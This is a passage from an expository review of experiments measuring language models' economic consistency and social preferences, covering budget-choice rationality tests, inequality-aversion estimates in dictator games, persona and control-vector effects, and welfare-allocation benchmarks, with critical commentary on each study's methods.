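Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran what they call the first study of this kind. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, now long outdated, divide 100 tokens between two goods in 25 rounds with random prices. Depending on the task, the goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for itself and for another person, or meat and tomatoes. They repeated each task 100 times at a temperature of 0. In the giving task, 81 of the 100 runs had a CCEI of 1, and the average was 0.997. People who did the same task averaged 0.967. Almost all simulated random choosers (99.9%) broke GARP.

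These scores don't rule out that GPT was just dividing the tokens equally. Chen and colleagues also found that it took less of a good when the relative price rose, but an equal split would produce the same pattern, because the same tokens buy fewer points at a higher price. In the giving task, the rank correlation between relative price and relative amount was −0.951 for GPT and −0.681 for people, and it would be −1 for a player who always spent 50 tokens on each side. The function they later fitted to GPT's giving is better evidence against a fixed split. It implies that when one person's points cost twice as much as the other's, GPT spent about two thirds of its tokens on the cheaper side.

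GPT's consistency depended heavily on how the prompt presented the prices. The original prompts gave prices in points per token. When Chen and colleagues instead gave them in tokens per point, leaving the budgets unchanged, the average CCEI fell to 0.698 in the giving task and fell by less in the other three. Offering 11 ready-made divisions instead of a free choice also lowered the scores, to 0.871 for giving. People became less consistent too, but by a smaller amount. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT fell back on a 50/50 split when the wording was unfamiliar. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always split either the tokens or the points equally would still have scored 1.

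Two years later, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and giving tasks with four models. They ran each condition 100 times. In the main version, the model made one decision at a time, with its earlier decisions still in the conversation. In one variation, all 25 decisions were in a single prompt, and in another the model had to pick from 21 options. The average CCEIs for giving were as follows:

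| Model | One decision at a time | All in one prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

In comparable experiments, people's average consistency scores have ranged from 0.860 to 0.967. The two larger models were more consistent than people in every format, and the two small ones only in some formats. In all three formats, the model's context includes at least some of the other rounds when it decides, which may help it stay consistent. The scores don't measure consistency across separate conversations.

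Wang and colleagues also gave the models personas, such as an occupation or an age. The personas significantly changed the models' choices in 36% of tests in games like the dictator game, but they never significantly changed the CCEI in the budget tasks. Both results can hold because a persona can replace one consistent way of dividing money with another. However, Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" made models substantially less consistent, so the effect may depend on the model or the task.

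### Moral questions and richer tests

The usual budgets don't work for survey answers because a higher answer is not always better. Someone may think the right answer to a question is 3 out of 5 and dislike both 2 and 4. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, dealt with this by measuring answers from different corners of the scale. He asked 39 models how far they agreed, from 0 to 5, with five statements, for example that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. Each model answered freely in one round, then had to choose from 100 listed sets of answers in each of 160 rounds. In every listed set, the distances of the five answers from a given corner added up to 12, with one of the questions counting double. Across the rounds, moving closer to the preferred answer on one question therefore meant moving further from it on others.

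The 100 options were a random sample, so the option a perfectly consistent model would have chosen might be missing. Seror therefore didn't require models to satisfy GARP. He compared each model's consistency with that of 1,000 simulated datasets of random choices from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95% of their simulated datasets, and two of those seven were more consistent than 99%. About two of 39 models would pass the 95% threshold by chance, so the result suggests some real structure, though any particular one of the seven could have passed by chance. One of them was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Several others always picked "Option 1", which amounts to choosing at random because the lists were in random order.

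Even the seven successful models did not satisfy GARP exactly. Seror estimated that their ideal answers lay between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale. A model that always chose the set nearest to the middle would also be consistent, so the result may reflect a tendency to give moderate answers as much as a view about honesty or privacy.

Andrews, an economist at MIT, argues that researchers should make these tests much more demanding. Language models can answer thousands of budget questions cheaply, so the budgets can involve many goods, and a second model can search for prices likely to expose inconsistent choices. Researchers can also describe the same budget in several ways and count disagreements between the descriptions as violations. If a model passed this stricter test, no other test of the same data could show that its choices were inconsistent with a well-behaved utility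 function, because GARP captures everything that such a function implies for budget choices. Andrews stresses that the function could still be terrible.

### Asking for numbers instead of choices

Developers sometimes ask a model directly how much an option is worth to a user, instead of asking it to choose between options. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether one utility function could reproduce such answers. They gave each model a short description of a person's preferences and asked two types of question about flights, apartments and hotels. One was the most the person would pay for an item. The other was how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as attractive as another.

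Suppose hotel A costs $200 and hotel B costs $260. If the model estimates that the person would pay up to $250 for A and $330 for B, then A would leave the person $50 better off and B $70. The model should therefore answer that B could cost $20 more before the two were equally attractive. If it instead answers that B would have to be $10 cheaper to match A, its two answers imply different choices of hotel.

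Ford and colleagues asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 300 such questions, 15 times each, and compared the average answers. They assumed only that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price, and used whatever item values fitted best. They ran nine tests on each model, one for each combination of item type and description of a person. Five models failed all nine, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed four.

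With the best-fitting values, the typical gap between the utility function and the model's average answers was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. Qwen had the largest gap for hotels but failed the fewest tests, probably because its answers varied more from call to call, which makes a real inconsistency harder to detect. In one to six of the 48 direct comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two types of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

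This test is stricter than GARP because it requires the dollar amounts to add up as well as the rankings to be consistent. What people say they would pay also depends on the wording of the question, and Ford and colleagues did not test any people, so we can't tell whether the models did worse. The models were also estimating someone else's preferences. Their answers show that a model may lack a single stable estimate of what a described person wants, but they don't show what the model itself would choose in a game.

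### One ranking or several

GARP and the CCEI treat every choice as exact. But when a model answers the same question differently from one draw to the next, a contradiction may be noise around a single ranking. Choice probabilities can help show whether it is. If the probability of choosing one option over another rises with the gap between their utilities, as it does under the logit rule, the choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at a rate at least as high as either of those. This follows because the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. For example, if the two rates are 70% and 80%, the model must choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

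Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven models with public weights. Each model compared every pair among 50 items in four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, deciding which of two people a runaway car should kill, picking the city with the larger population, and picking the isotope with the longer half-life. The last two tasks have correct answers, so they measure knowledge rather than preference.

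They compared the average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity with the shortfall that a single noisy ranking would produce by chance. To estimate this chance level, they scored items by how often they won, fitted a rising curve from score gaps to choice probabilities, and simulated 1,000 datasets. Mixing prompts or orders could itself create violations, so they repeated the test within each of eight combinations of prompt and order. The shortfall exceeded the chance level in all eight combinations for every model and task. The median excess across the eight combinations ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

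The labels are a weak point because, according to the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, each pair of items kept the same two random letters under every prompt and order. Holding the prompt and order fixed would therefore not remove a bias towards certain letters. The paper claims to control for label bias but reports no separate check of it.

Chawla and colleagues propose that the models switch between several rankings, each internally consistent. Suppose a model ranks the earlier allocations (9, 1), (6, 6) and (4, 10) by its own payoff in 60% of draws and by the smallest payoff in the other 40%. It then chooses (9, 1) over (6, 6) 60% of the time and (6, 6) over (4, 10) every time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require it to choose (9, 1) over (4, 10) every time, but it does so in only 60% of draws.

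Economists would still call this a random utility model, because the chooser maximises some utility function in every draw. The test excludes a narrower model, in which each item has one fixed utility plus random noise that is independent across items and has the same distribution for all of them. The paper uses "random utility model" only for that narrower case. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish a mixture of rankings from noise that is correlated between items.

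To estimate how many rankings each model needs, they fitted mixtures of up to five. The figures below are effective numbers, which equal 1 when a single ranking carries all the weight:

| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | Half-lives | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
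| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

A single ranking was enough in eight of the 28 cases. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the car dilemmas, where it consistently protected children and pregnant women. But its choices there violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than chance would explain, so a mixture of rankings can't explain every violation. The highest estimates are also doubtful, because they are just below the limit of five rankings and in simulations the method reliably recovered the true rankings only when there were four or fewer. Four of the 28 fits also had technical problems.

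The best evidence for mixtures comes from prediction. Chawla and colleagues left out a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the rankings to the rest and predicted the missing choices. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking, and the gains were largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives. A bias towards particular letters couldn't produce these gains, because the letters on one pair carry no information about another pair.

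A model whose choices fit several rankings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the one with the most weight. A model can hardly have competing values about Denver's population, so Chawla and colleagues attribute the multiple rankings in the factual tasks to confusion about particular items. They attribute the multiple rankings in the car dilemmas to competing values, but the choices alone don't rule out confusion there.

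## Estimating how a model weighs its own payoff against others'

GARP can show that some utility function fits a player's choices, but not how much weight the function gives to the other player. To find that weight, economists assume a formula with a few unknown numbers and look for the values that make the observed choices most likely. The result describes a social preference, which treats the player's own payoff differently from everyone else's, whereas an impartial welfare function treats all players' payoffs the same way. Researchers can test for this difference before estimating anything.

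### Swapping who is "self"

Suppose Ann and Ben can receive one of three allocations. X gives Ann 9 points and Ben 1, Y gives Ann 4 and Ben 10, and Z gives each 6. A researcher asks a model to rank the three in two separate prompts, telling it that it is Ann in one and Ben in the other, and changes nothing else.

| What the chooser maximises | Ranking as Ann | Ranking as Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | X, Z, Y | Y, Z, X |
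| Other's payoff | Y, Z, X | X, Z, Y |
| Total | Y, Z, X | Y, Z, X |
| Smallest payoff | Z, Y, X | Z, Y, X |

If a model's ranking of the allocations changes with its role, it isn't applying an impartial welfare function. An unchanged ranking is weaker evidence of impartiality, because a model that always ranked the allocations in the order listed would also produce one.

Hosseini and Khanna asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for the fairest way to divide some goods, first as an outsider and then as one of the recipients in a problem with the same structure. All four models' answers changed, whereas people's answers to the same two problems had not changed significantly in an earlier experiment. When Hosseini and Khanna assigned the models to different recipients in turn, some answers favoured the model's own role and others sacrificed it,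 so the models were neither impartial nor consistently selfish. Some of the change may be ordinary sensitivity to the prompt, since the models' answers also depended on the order in which it listed the goods or the people.

### Two formulas for a social preference

The most widely used formula comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed it in 1999. For a player who receives x while the other receives y, it is

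u = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

Here α measures aversion to being behind, often called envy, and β measures aversion to being ahead, often called guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β lies between 0 and 1 and is no larger than α.

In 2002, Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published an alternative with a weight on the other player's payoff:

u = (1 − w)x + wy, where w = ρ when the player is ahead and w = σ when it is behind.

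Charness and Rabin's full version adds a term for punishing a player who has behaved badly, which doesn't matter in a dictator game. Without that term, their formula is the same as Fehr and Schmidt's, with ρ = β and σ = −α, but they disagree about the signs. Suppose a player can choose between (4, 4) and (4, 10), with its own payoff first. A player with Fehr and Schmidt's envy picks (4, 4) because the second option puts it behind, while a player with a positive σ picks (4, 10) because the other person gains and it loses nothing. Charness and Rabin found that their human subjects cared more about raising payoffs, especially the lowest ones, than about reducing gaps.

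The second formula also shows when a social preference is impartial. Under allocation X, the chooser's utility is 9 − 8ρ as Ann and 1 + 8σ as Ben. These are equal only if ρ + σ = 1, and the same condition applies to every unequal allocation. A player who maximises the total (ρ = σ = ½) meets it, as does one who maximises the smallest payoff (ρ = 1, σ = 0). Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions make ρ + σ zero or negative, so a player who fits them always fails the swap test.

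Such a player can still make the same first choice in both roles. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.7, it ranks the allocations Z, X, Y when playing Ann and Z, Y, X when playing Ben. A researcher who recorded only the top choice would see the equal split, Z, both times and could mistake the player for impartial. The test should therefore include menus without an equal split.

Charness and Rabin's version for larger groups combines the two ideas explicitly:

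u = (1 − γ) × own payoff + γ × [δ × smallest payoff + (1 − δ) × total].

The part in square brackets is an impartial welfare function, and γ determines how much it counts. A selfish player has γ = 0, and an impartial one has γ = 1.

Mei and colleagues published an early and influential estimate in a 2024 *PNAS* paper comparing ChatGPT with human players. They estimated that the chatbots played as if maximising the average of their own and their partner's payoffs, which corresponds to ρ = σ = ½. But a player with exactly these weights is indifferent between all divisions of a fixed pot, since the average is the same for each. The estimate therefore can't explain why a chatbot in a dictator game would choose an equal split over any other.

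Einwiller and colleagues found that Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B frequently gave the other player most of the money. No amount of inequality aversion can explain this, because giving away more than half reduces the giver's payoff and creates a gap between the players. Giving this much requires σ above ½, meaning that a player who is behind gives the other player's payoff more weight than its own.

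Fehr and Charness (2024) review experiments with people and conclude that a large majority have some sort of social preference, while a minority are purely self-interested. A model that puts positive weight on others' payoffs would therefore not be unusual, and any difference from people would have to be in the size of the weights.

### Ten models in the dictator game

Cook and colleagues estimated the payoff weights for models they could download and run themselves: Gemma 3, OLMo 2, three models from Mistral, three versions of Phi 4, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. They excluded closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude because others could not reliably reproduce the results.

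As a check, eight of the models first played the "pie game", in which one player divides a pot into two accounts and the other chooses which account to take. Even a selfish player should divide the pot equally, because the other player will take the larger account. The average offers were all between about 46% and 60%, and the wording made little difference.

In the dictator game, wording mattered much more. Cook and colleagues used three prompts. One asked the model to advise "Player A", the dictator. Another told the model that it was Player A, and the third asked it to divide money with the person writing the prompt. Their regressions imply the following average offers, as shares of the pot, when the prompt did not ask for an explanation:

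| Model | Adviser to Player A | Player A | Dividing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Phi 4 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
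| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Llama 4 Scout advised Player A to give almost nothing but gave nearly half when it was Player A itself. Cook and colleagues take this as evidence that a model's role strongly influences its behaviour. However, only the adviser prompt tells the model that Player A's objective is to get as many points as possible. Scout may have advised giving less because it was an adviser or because the prompt told it what to maximise. Adding the same sentence to the player prompt would help separate these explanations. The last column is also hard to interpret because the recipient is the user, whom chatbot developers train models to please. An offer there may reflect a tendency to satisfy the user more than concern for people in general.

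Cook and colleagues report that the size of the pot made no meaningful difference, and they regard this as a sign of consistent preferences. The Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts this, since doubling both payoffs doubles every utility and leaves the best share unchanged. But they report the effect as 0.000 per dollar, and an effect that rounds to zero could still add up over a pot of several hundred dollars. Their foreign-exchange version of the game, which measures the pot on a logarithmic scale, provides better support, since none of its estimated effects was statistically significant. The result doesn't hold for every model. Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash became much more generous as the amount grew, whereas people tend to become less generous.

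### What the offers reveal about the weights

To estimate the weights, Cook and colleagues applied the Fehr-Schmidt formula to a pot of size 1. They use α for aversion to being ahead and β for aversion to being behind, the reverse of the usual labels. With the usual labels, the utility of offering a share p is

v(p) = (1 − p) − β × max(1 − 2p, 0) − α × max(2p − 1, 0).

For offers up to half, this simplifies to v(p) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)p. If β is below ½, utility falls as the offer rises, so the best offer is zero. If β is above ½, utility rises until the offer reaches half, then falls at a rate of 1 + 2α, so half is the best offer as long as the player doesn't enjoy being behind. A model that always offers half could therefore have any β above ½, such as 0.6 or 60.

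Under the formula, an offer such as 35% is also never the single best choice. At β = ½ exactly, all offers from zero to half are equally good. A model that regularly offered 35%, as Phi 4 Reasoning Plus roughly did on average under two of the prompts, would look like a noisy version of one whose best offer was half or nothing.

Cook and colleagues allowed for noise by using the logit rule, under which better offers are more likely but not certain. In principle, the frequency of near misses can reveal how steeply utility falls away from the best offer. But the steepness of the predicted frequencies also depends on the precision, λ. The data can therefore determine only two quantities:

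λ(2β − 1) for offers below half, and λ(1 + 2α) for offers above half.

Dictator games with a fixed pot determine only two quantities, which isn't enough to estimate three unknowns. For Mistral Small 3.2, the published estimates are β = 2.32, α = 1.75 and λ = 3.4, but β = 1.12, α = 0.26 and λ = 10 give the same probability for every offer, apart from rounding. More games of this kind wouldn't help to choose between them. When the total is fixed, each extra dollar a player keeps widens the gap by two dollars, so the data can't separate a desire for money from a tolerance for being ahead.

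Cook and colleagues report their estimates as logarithms. The first two columns below show them as ordinary numbers. The last column gives all values of β that would fit the offers equally well if α is not negative.

| Model | Published β (ahead) | Published α (behind) | Values of β that fit equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 1.49 or more |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.87 or more |
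| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.90 or more |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.82 or more |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.80 or more |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.75 or more |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.70 or more |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.71 or more |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0 to 0.46 |

Gemma 3 is missing because its offers were always zero. The published standard errors are small for most models, but this doesn't remove the ambiguity, because they may be small only because the fitting procedure tends to stop at the same one of many equally good answers.

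Cook and colleagues conclude that all of these models except Maverick are more averse to inequality than people are. Their human figures, also converted from logarithms, are 0.42 for aversion to being ahead and 0.49 for aversion to being behind, and they cite a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi (2022). But Nunnari and Pozzi put average aversion to being ahead at 0.290 and average aversion to being behind at 0.426. The reversed labels seem to have led Cook and colleagues to compare the models' aversion to being ahead with people's aversion to being behind. A December 2022 revision, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, which draws on 289 estimates from 40 articles, raised the averages to 0.331 for being ahead and 0.467 for being behind.

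Correcting the benchmark strengthens the conclusion that the models dislike being ahead more than people do. Even at the lowest values that fit their offers, eight of the nine models have a β (aversion to being ahead) of at least 0.70, more than twice the human average. The offers don't support the conclusion that the models also dislike being behind more than people do, because they are consistent with any α (aversion to being behind) from zero upwards.

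Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can rationalise essentially any behaviour in this game. But a single pair of weights can't produce two separate clusters of offers, one near zero and one near half, which several models showed across the different prompts. It can describe at most one of the clusters well.

A better experiment would vary the total payoff as well as the split. If a model chooses (6, 6) over (10, 4), β is above 0.67, and if it also chooses (14, 4) over (6, 6), β is below 0.80. Zhang and colleagues used dictator games in which each dollar given became 25 cents or $4 for the recipient, but to test an intervention on the model, not to estimate these weights.

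More recently, Abels and colleagues used three games with several rounds to estimate together the weights models place on their own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and damage to the environment. In such games a choice also depends on what a player expects the others to do, so the estimates have to account for those expectations too. There is less evidence on the largest commercial models. Buchanan and Foster estimated utility functions for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but only for investment risk, where no other player's payoff is at stake. None of these works gives Fehr-Schmidt weights for the most capable models of late 2026.

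### Personas, disguises and control vectors

If the weights a model places on its own and others' payoffs are a stable property of the model, changing the story around the game should not affect them. Cook and colleagues tried to change the offers in three ways.

The researchers first had the models play 60 detailed fictional people from an Nvidia dataset, collecting about 25,000 answers per model. The persona explained roughly two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for each of the other six models reported. With a persona, Gemma 3 no longer always offered zero. The other models' offers mostly stayed the same, but their explanations changed. For example, Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant named Kathleen, offered 45% and justified it in the language of professional judgement.

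Disguising the game worked better. Cook and colleagues kept the arithmetic of the dictator game but rewrote it as a scenario about a currency trader offering a buyer a discount, a traveller selling leftover yen, or a landlord deciding whether to lower the rent. OLMo 2, which offered about half in the plain game, offered 22% in one landlord version and 6% in the other. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the currency versions. Gemma 3's offer instead rose from zero in the plain game to about 13% as a landlord.

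Cook and colleagues chose these stories partly because people give less to strangers than to those they feel close to. Their results cast doubt on that explanation for the models. In one pair of prompts, the buyer of the yen was either the seller's best friend or an acquaintance, and none of the five models offered significantly more to the friend. Their other explanation is that the disguise stops a model from recognising a famous experiment and recalling what people usually do in it, and the models' written reasoning gives this some support.

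The disguises change the question as well as the story. Most of them ask what somebody else should do, which makes the model an adviser again, and Llama 4 Scout already offered nearly nothing as an adviser without any disguise. In one landlord prompt, a tenant asks how large a rent cut to expect. The answer is a forecast of the landlord's behaviour, so it doesn't measure how the model weighs its own payoff against others'.

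The last method changes the model's internal activity. Cook and colleagues ran pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent", and recorded the difference in activity. They added a multiple of this difference, called a control vector, to the model's activity while it answered a new prompt. Adding it in the "rational" direction moved offers in the plain dictator game towards zero, and reversing it moved them towards half. At extreme strengths, the vector made even Gemma 3 share. The prompts used to build the vector were all about currency trading, so its effect on the plain game suggests that it captures something more general than the wording of one task.

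Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar result with Llama-3.1-8B. They built their vector from generous and selfish play in the dictator game and applied it to a trust game, in which an investor sends money they may not get back. Applying the vector in the generous direction raised the average investment from 16.4% of the endowment to 43.2%, while applying it in the selfish direction lowered it to 2.8%. The same vector barely changed the answers to three numerical puzzles, so it wasn't just making every number larger.

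### Weaker results in job search

Cook and colleagues then gave eight of the models a task with no other person in it. Each day, an unemployed worker is offered a job at some wage. The worker can accept and earn that wage every day from then on, or refuse, collect a benefit for the day and wait for another offer. A consistent worker accepts any wage above some threshold and refuses any below it. A more patient worker holds out for a higher wage, so the threshold implies a discount factor, which is the value today of a dollar tomorrow.

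Many of the models did not behave this way. Nearly all of them sometimes accepted a wage lower than the benefit. Gemma 3, the largest model in this part of the study, almost always had a clear threshold, but Mistral v0.3, the smallest, accepted nearly everything, and the reasoning versions of Phi 4 did worse than the ordinary one. Some clear thresholds didn't correspond to any possible discount factor. For Gemma 3, the regressions include 1,080 thresholds but only 874 discount factors. For Mistral v0.3, they include 134 thresholds and no discount factors.

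Where Cook and colleagues could estimate a discount factor, the averages ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8. Even at 0.8 per day, $100 in ten days would be worth only $11 today. Framing the choice around a job rather than the sale of a financial asset raised the estimate by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.52 for OLMo 2. Personas explained little of the variation, and a control vector that worked on Phi 4 had no effect on Gemma 3.

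These numbers probably don't measure patience. The job prompt told the model to maximise its lifetime income, so it should have discounted future income only for the risk that the worker dies. A model with a discount factor of 0.5 therefore either ignored the instruction or miscalculated. The thresholds suggest miscalculation. A higher risk of death should make a worker less choosy, but it had no significant effect for seven of the eight models, and it made OLMo 2 choosier.

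### Whether "utilitarian" describes the model or the task

Researchers have had models act as outside planners and concluded that models are utilitarian, meaning that they favour a high total payoff over equality.

The largest such test is *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, from October 2025. Each of 20 models assigned tasks one at a time to 12 smaller language models of very different ability. The tasks were questions about mathematics or facts, arranged in 63 sequences of 50. The researchers measured efficiency as correct answers per unit of cost, and fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient received. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone receives the same number and close to 1 when one recipient gets everything. A model's score is based on the product of efficiency and fairness. For comparison, the researchers also allocated tasks using simple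 rules instead of a language model.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: choose among the most efficient so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (highest score of any model) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (most efficient model) | 0.446 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
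| Grok 4 (least efficient model) | 0.619 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 High (lowest score) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

All 20 models distributed the tasks much less equally than chance would, which is the basis for calling them utilitarian. But the results don't suggest that the models successfully pursued a high total. The best model achieved little more than half the efficiency of the third rule, which a planner that wanted efficiency above all could have followed. Grok 4 was barely more efficient than random choice and less efficient than the rule that aimed for equality. Random choice also scored higher than 15 of the 20 models.

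Mistaken beliefs may explain part of the inequality. At the start, each allocator saw a public rating of every recipient's ability. The models with the weakest scores tended to keep relying on these ratings even when the recipients' results were mediocre. The prompt also included only the last three turns, so the models had limited evidence to correct a first impression. An allocator that favours a few recipients because it wrongly believes they are the best may have the same welfare function as one that spreads the tasks widely.

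The word "utilitarian" is also questionable here because the benchmark defines a recipient's welfare as the number of tasks it receives. Each task goes to one recipient, so total welfare hardly depends on who gets it, except that a failed task goes to someone else and adds to the count. A utilitarian maximising total welfare would therefore have almost no reason to favour the able recipients. The models appear to favour productivity instead.

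The balance also shifted when the researchers changed the instructions. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to a single sentence of reasoning lowered its fairness from 0.59 to 0.45 and made it more efficient. Threatening penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average across ten models, and by 0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4, but greatly reduced efficiency. The researchers describe this as social influence on the models' preferences. But the threat also changes the task, and a model with no preference about distribution could respond by following the new instruction.

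Hosseini and Khanna found that the stated intention mattered in their experiment too. The models maximised the total unless the prompt explicitly asked for fairness, and even then they seldom chose equality. In one problem with a single perfectly equal solution, 32.6% of people proposed it, while GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts and the other three models never did.

The models' explanations suggest that their method of calculation is partly responsible. The models often went through the goods one by one, giving each to whoever valued it most. In the earlier example, one person values the three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the other values them at 35, 40 and 25. This method gives the first person the first and third goods and the other person the second. The result, 80 and 40, is the division with the highest total, but the method doesn't require calculating a total. The equal division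 leaves a good unused, so it is hard to find by going through the goods one at a time. When Hosseini and Khanna told GPT-4o that it cared about minimising inequality, it still minimised inequality in only about 17% of its answers, and the other models almost never did.

They then listed four or five divisions and asked for the fairest, so that the models no longer had to search for one. In the problem where GPT-4o had found the equal division once in 100 attempts, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each chose it from the list more than 80% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a similar list, chose equal divisions less than 2% of the time and most often picked the division with the highest total. Difficulty in finding the equal division can't explain Gemini's choices, so they are better evidence that it favours a high total than are the divisions it had to construct itself.

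## Separating what a model values from what it expects and how it plans

In a dictator game, a player can choose without predicting what the other will do. When both players act, a player's choice can also depend on what it expects the other to do, and when a game has several rounds, on how it plans ahead. Researchers who want to learn a model's values from such games have to account for expectations, planning and error.

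### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

Take Affonso's payoffs again: 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 against 0 for a lone defector. Suppose a player values its own payoff plus w times the other's, and expects the other to cooperate with probability q. Its expected utilities are

cooperate: q(3 + 3w) + (1 − q)(5w) = 3q + (5 − 2q)w

defect: 5q + (1 − q)(1 + w) = 1 + 4q + (1 − q)w.

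The player cooperates if the first is larger, which simplifies to

w > (1 + q)/(4 − q).

The required w is 0.25 for a player who is sure the other will defect, 0.43 for one who thinks both actions equally likely, and 0.67 for one who is sure the other will cooperate. It rises with q because cooperating with a defector lowers the player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers it by 2 and raises the other's by 3. A player with w = 0.4 therefore cooperates if q is below 3/7 and defects if q is higher, even though its values are the same in both cases.

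Expectations have the opposite effect on a player who dislikes unequal payoffs. With weights of 0.6 on both envy and guilt in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, this player cooperates only if q is above 0.8, because matching the other player's action avoids unequal payoffs. Greater confidence that the other player will cooperate might therefore lead the first type of player to stop cooperating and this type to start.

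Error adds another unknown. Suppose a model cooperates in 30% of rounds and thinks the other player equally likely to do either. Under the logit rule, a selfish player (w = 0) with a precision of 0.56 fits this behavior as well as a player with w = 0.3 and a precision of 1.9. Changing only the other player's payoffs could distinguish the two players, since a selfish player would ignore the change. But the model might expect the other player to act differently under the new payoffs, and then even a selfish player could change its choices.

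### Several rounds

A selfish player can have good reason to cooperate when the game continues. Suppose the other player cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Let δ be the discount factor from one round to the next. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), and defecting now is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The first is at least as large when

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 0.5.

Now suppose the game lasts exactly ten rounds and points count the same in every round. A selfish player who plans ahead cooperates nine times and defects in the last round, earning 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points. A selfish player who considers only the current round defects from the start and earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. Their cooperation rates are 90% and 0%, although both care only about their own points. The last round is better evidence of what a player values, because there are no later rounds for the choice to affect.

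Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 entered the repeated prisoner's dilemma willing to cooperate only until the other player defected once, after which it defected for the rest of the game. It became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes. The payoffs hadn't changed, so the information probably affected GPT-4's expectations rather than its values.

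They also tested a game in which the players prefer different options but both do better by choosing the same one. The other player alternated between the two options. GPT-4 tended to stick with the option it preferred instead of following this pattern, which looks selfish. But it could predict the alternation when asked, and it coordinated better when it had to predict the other player's choice before making its own. At least part of the problem, then, was that GPT-4 did not use predictions it was able to make.

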